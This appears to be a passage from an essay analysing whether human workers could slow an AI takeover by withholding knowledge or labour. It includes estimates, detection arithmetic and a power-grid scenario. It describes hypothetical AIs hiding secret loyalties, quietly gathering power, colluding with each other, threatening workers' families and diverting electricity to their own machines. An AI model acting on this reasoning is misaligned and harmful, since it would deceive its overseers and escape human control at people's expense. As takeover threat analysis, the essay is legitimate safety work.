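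An AI may also need people's physical labor without needing their knowledge. Cotra imagines workers who wear cameras on their heads while an AI tells them through earpieces what to do. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, not the thousand or so that Cotra suggests. Someone would have to be at a particular mine in Chile, for instance, to do the 1 percent of the work that a machine could not. These workers could strike, but they could not withhold knowledge that the AI was giving them.

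Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call this stage "AI-directed human labour" and estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect individual workers to become twice as productive, better-run organisations to triple output, and the number of manual workers to double as office staff lose their jobs. The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round down. They describe the estimate as rough, and it assumes that workers follow the advice they get. They say the speed of the change would depend on "human factors", but do not estimate what would happen if workers held back.

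How much leverage people would keep depends on what the AI could use instead.

- Records remove most of the leverage of people whose work already takes place in emails, documents and recorded calls. They remove less from people who repair machines or lay cables, because data about physical work are scarcer and cost more to collect.
- Sensors remove the leverage of a skill that people have to use in order to do their jobs. Dexter, in *Meet the humans training robots at the 'arm farm'*, describes chefs, nurses and plumbers who wear cameras and pressure-sensitive gloves so that robots can learn from them. A sensor cannot pick up a method that its wearer has decided not to use.
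- Other informants remove nearly all the leverage of a fact that several people know, since one of them is likely to talk. They do nothing to the leverage of someone who is the only person to know it.
- Trial and error removes leverage where mistakes are cheap and their results appear quickly. A person keeps more of it if a wrong guess could wreck an expensive machine.
- Robots remove the leverage that comes from labour, so a walkout does less damage. They remove less of the leverage that comes from knowledge, because a robot at the waterworks would still have to learn which valve sticks.

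The first premise is therefore true today, and it will probably stay true longest for people who look after equipment in particular places. It is already much weaker for office staff.

### Would people know whom they were working for?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people respond to what they believe a technology will do to them, often before it has done it. He thinks stories about a gradual AI takeover leave this out and treat people as static onlookers. He points to protests that have already begun, including hunger strikes, attempts to spoil AI training data, and the American screenwriters' strike for rules on using AI. He therefore expects serious conflict over AI before it is powerful enough to take control, which suggests that people might suspect an AI long before it had any power over them.

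Early suspicion could also wear off. In *AI 2027*, people remember earlier warnings about AI that never came true and dismiss those who say Agent-5 is gathering power. Its advice is good, incomes are rising and officials still seem to be in charge. Jedlička himself expects some people to become attached to AI systems that care for them or keep them company, and others to react against such systems.

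People in the Ruhr knew who the occupier was, because French soldiers arrived on a known date. By contrast, a French truck maker in 1941 received German orders through his usual business channels and was paid in francs. A worker under an AI might similarly get her instructions from the same company as before, on the same screen. Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems with "secret loyalties". These systems would appear to serve the law and the public while working for somebody else. If people lost control as gradually as Kulveit and colleagues expect, there might be no particular day when it happened.

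Knowing that the boss is an AI may not make people resist it either. The staff of the San Francisco shop knew Luna was managing them, and the baristas in Stockholm laughed at Mona's orders but still came to work. They had no reason to think either agent was dangerous. To resist, they would have needed to believe it was acting against people in general, which is much harder for shop and café staff to see than the fact that their boss is an AI.

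Some people would withhold knowledge without realising that it could slow an AI. The phone workers in China hid their methods to stay out of trouble, and office workers have started to remove useful details from the files they write for AI copies of themselves. An AI that came to power later would have less detailed records to work from. But people who hide what they know to protect their wages will usually reveal it for a good enough offer, and a ruler who controlled the economy could make one.

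### Would enough people refuse?

People who believed that an AI would kill them would have a stronger motive than anyone in Sedaka or Sialkot. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. He concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

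The number who refuse matters less than the number who don't. Suppose 5,000 engineers can repair a certain machine and the AI needs 1,000 of them. In general,

share who must cooperate = number the AI needs ÷ number who have the skill,

which here is 20 percent. The other 4,000 engineers could all refuse without stopping the repairs. In 1981 the quarter of American air traffic controllers who stayed at work were enough, with some help and a reduced timetable.

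The share becomes tiny as the AI needs fewer people. Cotra says an AI that needs a thousand people is much more dangerous than one that needs a million. Once it needs only thousands, it could get by with a small group of people who were willing or forced to help. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares AIs without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could hire helpers on Earth and would not need most people to agree.

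An AI would probably find people willing to help it. Jedlička expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc to form among those whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and this bloc would have money and political power. His theory therefore predicts that some people would side with the AI and others would oppose it. That division makes an orderly, unopposed takeover less likely, but it also lowers the chance that everyone with a vital skill would refuse to help.

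The supply of experts is likely to shrink as well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give two reasons in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Senior professionals turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them (the "Codifier's Curse"), and companies automate the simple work on which beginners used to learn. If only three people understood an old machine instead of thirty, each would have more leverage and they could agree on a plan more easily. But an AI would also find it easier to identify them, pay them a fortune or threaten their families.

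Refusing also costs money. Berlin paid the Ruhr's workers while they refused to work. An AI that controlled one country's banks could stop wages there, but other governments might still find ways to support the people. If it controlled the banks everywhere, people who refused would have to live on what they had stored or could grow, and on help from neighbours.

The threat of force could be worse than in the earlier cases, because governments have until now needed people to use force for them. Kulveit and colleagues note that police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and that a ruler cannot safely treat them or their families too badly. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that limit. People might still refuse to share what they know, just as the Poles still fought in 1939, but the cases give little reason to expect most workers to refuse for long. An AI would also have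 to work out who was refusing.

### Could the AI tell that they were holding back?

An AI questioning a worker would face the same difficulty Collins had with the Russian physicists and historians still have with Heisenberg. The AI shopkeepers missed even lies that a phone call would have exposed.

But an AI could question thousands of people and compare their answers. Suppose experienced waterworks operators know the answers to 80 percent of the questions an outsider might ask about their plants. An honest operator would then fail to answer about four questions out of 20. If another operator fails to answer 12, the AI has good reason to suspect withholding, because an honest operator would fail to answer at least 12 only about once in 10,000 times.

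If she holds back only one answer, she fails on five questions. An honest operator would do at least that badly 37 percent of the time, so the AI could not tell from her score whether she was holding back. Yet the missing answer might be the one that mattered most. The calculation also assumes that the AI knows how well an honest operator would do. If all the operators held back equally, the AI might conclude that operators know less than it had thought.

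An AI can catch false answers more easily than silence when it can try them out. If a worker told it how to adjust a valve, it could make the adjustment and measure the pressure. Testing works less well for advice about rare events, such as a flood that comes every thirty years, because the person who gave the advice may have retired before a flood shows whether it was right. Catalini and colleagues define a category of work that is hard both to automate and to verify. They were concerned with people checking AI, but an AI checking people would have the same trouble with results that take years to appear.

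An AI could also avoid judging motives, as Taylor did when he fined machinists for breakages. It could pay by results and dismiss anyone whose plant performed badly, whether she was hostile, ignorant or unlucky. This would punish some honest workers, and good ones might leave. Fear is also a poor way to make people careful, as Fenoaltea argued.

The AI could only ask about things it knew might matter. In Stockholm, for example, nobody lied to Mona about the stove. A more capable AI would think of more questions, but a worker who wasn't pressured to volunteer information could still stay silent about whatever it didn't ask, without lying. The fourth premise is most plausible for this kind of silence and least plausible when large numbers of people all claim to have forgotten how to do their jobs.

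### Would the delay come in time?

Cotra and Lee agree that AI still needs people but disagree widely about how long this will last. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to maintain and expand itself without any human help within ten years. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she calls five to ten years plausible. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and his middle estimate is fifty years. He expects it to take ten to twenty years just to go from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

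In 2026 robots were not close to replacing people in general. According to Cotra, factories were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these were not very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is their software, not their bodies. Lee also worries about repairs, since a robot that has to go back to the factory after only a week of work would not pay for itself. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a superintelligent AI with perfect simulations could not make current robots do everything people can, because their hands cannot match the strength and precision of human hands.

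Other writers expect a rapid change once robots can build robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots, which last took six years to double, could grow about as fast. Both estimates are for factories that already run without people. Growth could be much slower while people still have to help build the robots, which is also when withholding knowledge would have the most effect.

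A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. If an AI has N robots, needs M, and can double the number every D years, then

time needed = D × log₂(M/N).

Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. But production usually gets cheaper with experience. Suppose that after every three doublings the next ones take half as long, which is within the range Davidson and Hadshar think likely. The ten doublings then take

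3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years.

Withheld knowledge would add nine months if it made the first three doublings 25 percent slower, and about sixteen months if it made all ten 25 percent slower. But by the later doublings, robots would probably be doing most of the work that people had been slowing down.

Nine months could be valuable if somebody used them. The threshers in Sedaka needed just a few days, but Germany got better terms over the Ruhr only after the United States and Britain became involved. An army from outside freed occupied France. People living under an AI that ruled one country could hope for help from another, unless AIs controlled every strong country. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal.

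Delay could backfire if workers caused it only in countries where refusing was fairly safe, because those countries might fall behind countries where refusing was more dangerous. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth, and whether one country could outgrow all the others.

The AI could use the extra time too. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's network of copies does a century of thinking in six months. At that speed, a month's delay would give it nearly seventeen years to think about how to manage without the people causing the delay. The extra thinking might help it a good deal in finding out who was refusing and what they wanted, but might not help much with producing steel or silicon, because it would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

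### A power grid whose operators suspect the AI

Suppose an AI directs a country's electricity grid. It sends instructions to the control room through the grid company's ordinary software, and a human manager signs them. Over a few months, the operators notice that the instructions favour new data centres and robot factories over towns. They suspect that nobody controls the AI any more, but these customers may simply have paid for a more reliable supply.

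The operators of a power grid have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. They know things that the plans and logs leave out, such as how an old power station behaves on a very cold night, or why their predecessors made an exception to a rule years ago. They also notice when a plan that looks reasonable is going to cause trouble. They could keep any of this to themselves. Repair crews know even more about the condition of particular lines and substations.

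Control-room staff would probably lose their leverage first, because they already work through screens. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people operate factories, direct aircraft and perform surgery from a distance, so an AI with the same controls could do so too. Years of logs would show how the operators had used those controls. The repair crews would be harder to replace. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables as one of the jobs that still need people, and repairing overhead power lines is similar work. The AI could guide new crews through earpieces, but a mistake on high-voltage equipment can kill them.

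The AI might respond by asking retired operators, or staff at neighbouring grids, and comparing their answers. It could offer the crews more money, or dismiss whoever was on duty when something went wrong. It could also make the job easier, as the Federal Aviation Administration did by cutting flights. A grid that carries less power and keeps more in reserve leaves more room for error, so it depends less on its operators' judgement.

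Suppose the AI cuts the grid's supply from its normal 100 units of power to 80 so that it can manage without the operators' help. Some customers would then be short of power, and the AI would decide which ones.

| Use | Normal supply | Supply during the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | 10 |
| Factories and mines the AI relies on | 25 | 25 |
| Hospitals and waterworks | 5 | 5 |
| Homes, shops and everything else | 60 | 40 |

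Homes and shops lose a third of their electricity, while the AI loses none. If it were willing to cut off everyone else, its own machines would lose power only once supply fell below 35 units. The operators would have very little leverage over the AI, though a great deal over their neighbours. Similarly, slow repairs in the French tobacco factories hurt the women who ran the machines but not the head office.

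This might be harder for the AI than the table suggests. An uncontrolled blackout could cut power to the data centres too, although many have generators. The AI would also need the people who work in its factories and mines, and they could not work for long without heat, food and clean water. It could keep the power on in their districts and cut it elsewhere, but that would make the favouritism much more obvious, and more people might realise whom they were serving.

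Meanwhile, shops would lose refrigerated food, lifts would stop, and other residents who rely on medical equipment at home could die, possibly including the operators' own parents. The operators would be certain to cause harm, and they would be acting only on a suspicion.

Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is hostile and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that withholding what they know would stop it. Their silence then has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a disaster, so on average it does more good than harm only if that disaster is more than a hundred times as bad as the shortages. Someone who fears human extinction will say that it easily is. But the same reasoning would justify blackouts on a far weaker suspicion, including one based on a rumour or planted by a hostile government.

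The operators would gain more from better evidence than from a longer blackout. If they could show officials, engineers or another government what the instructions had been doing, others might be able to act while the grid kept running. Quiet withholding makes this harder, because people who hide their refusal from the AI also hide it from anyone who might join or help them.
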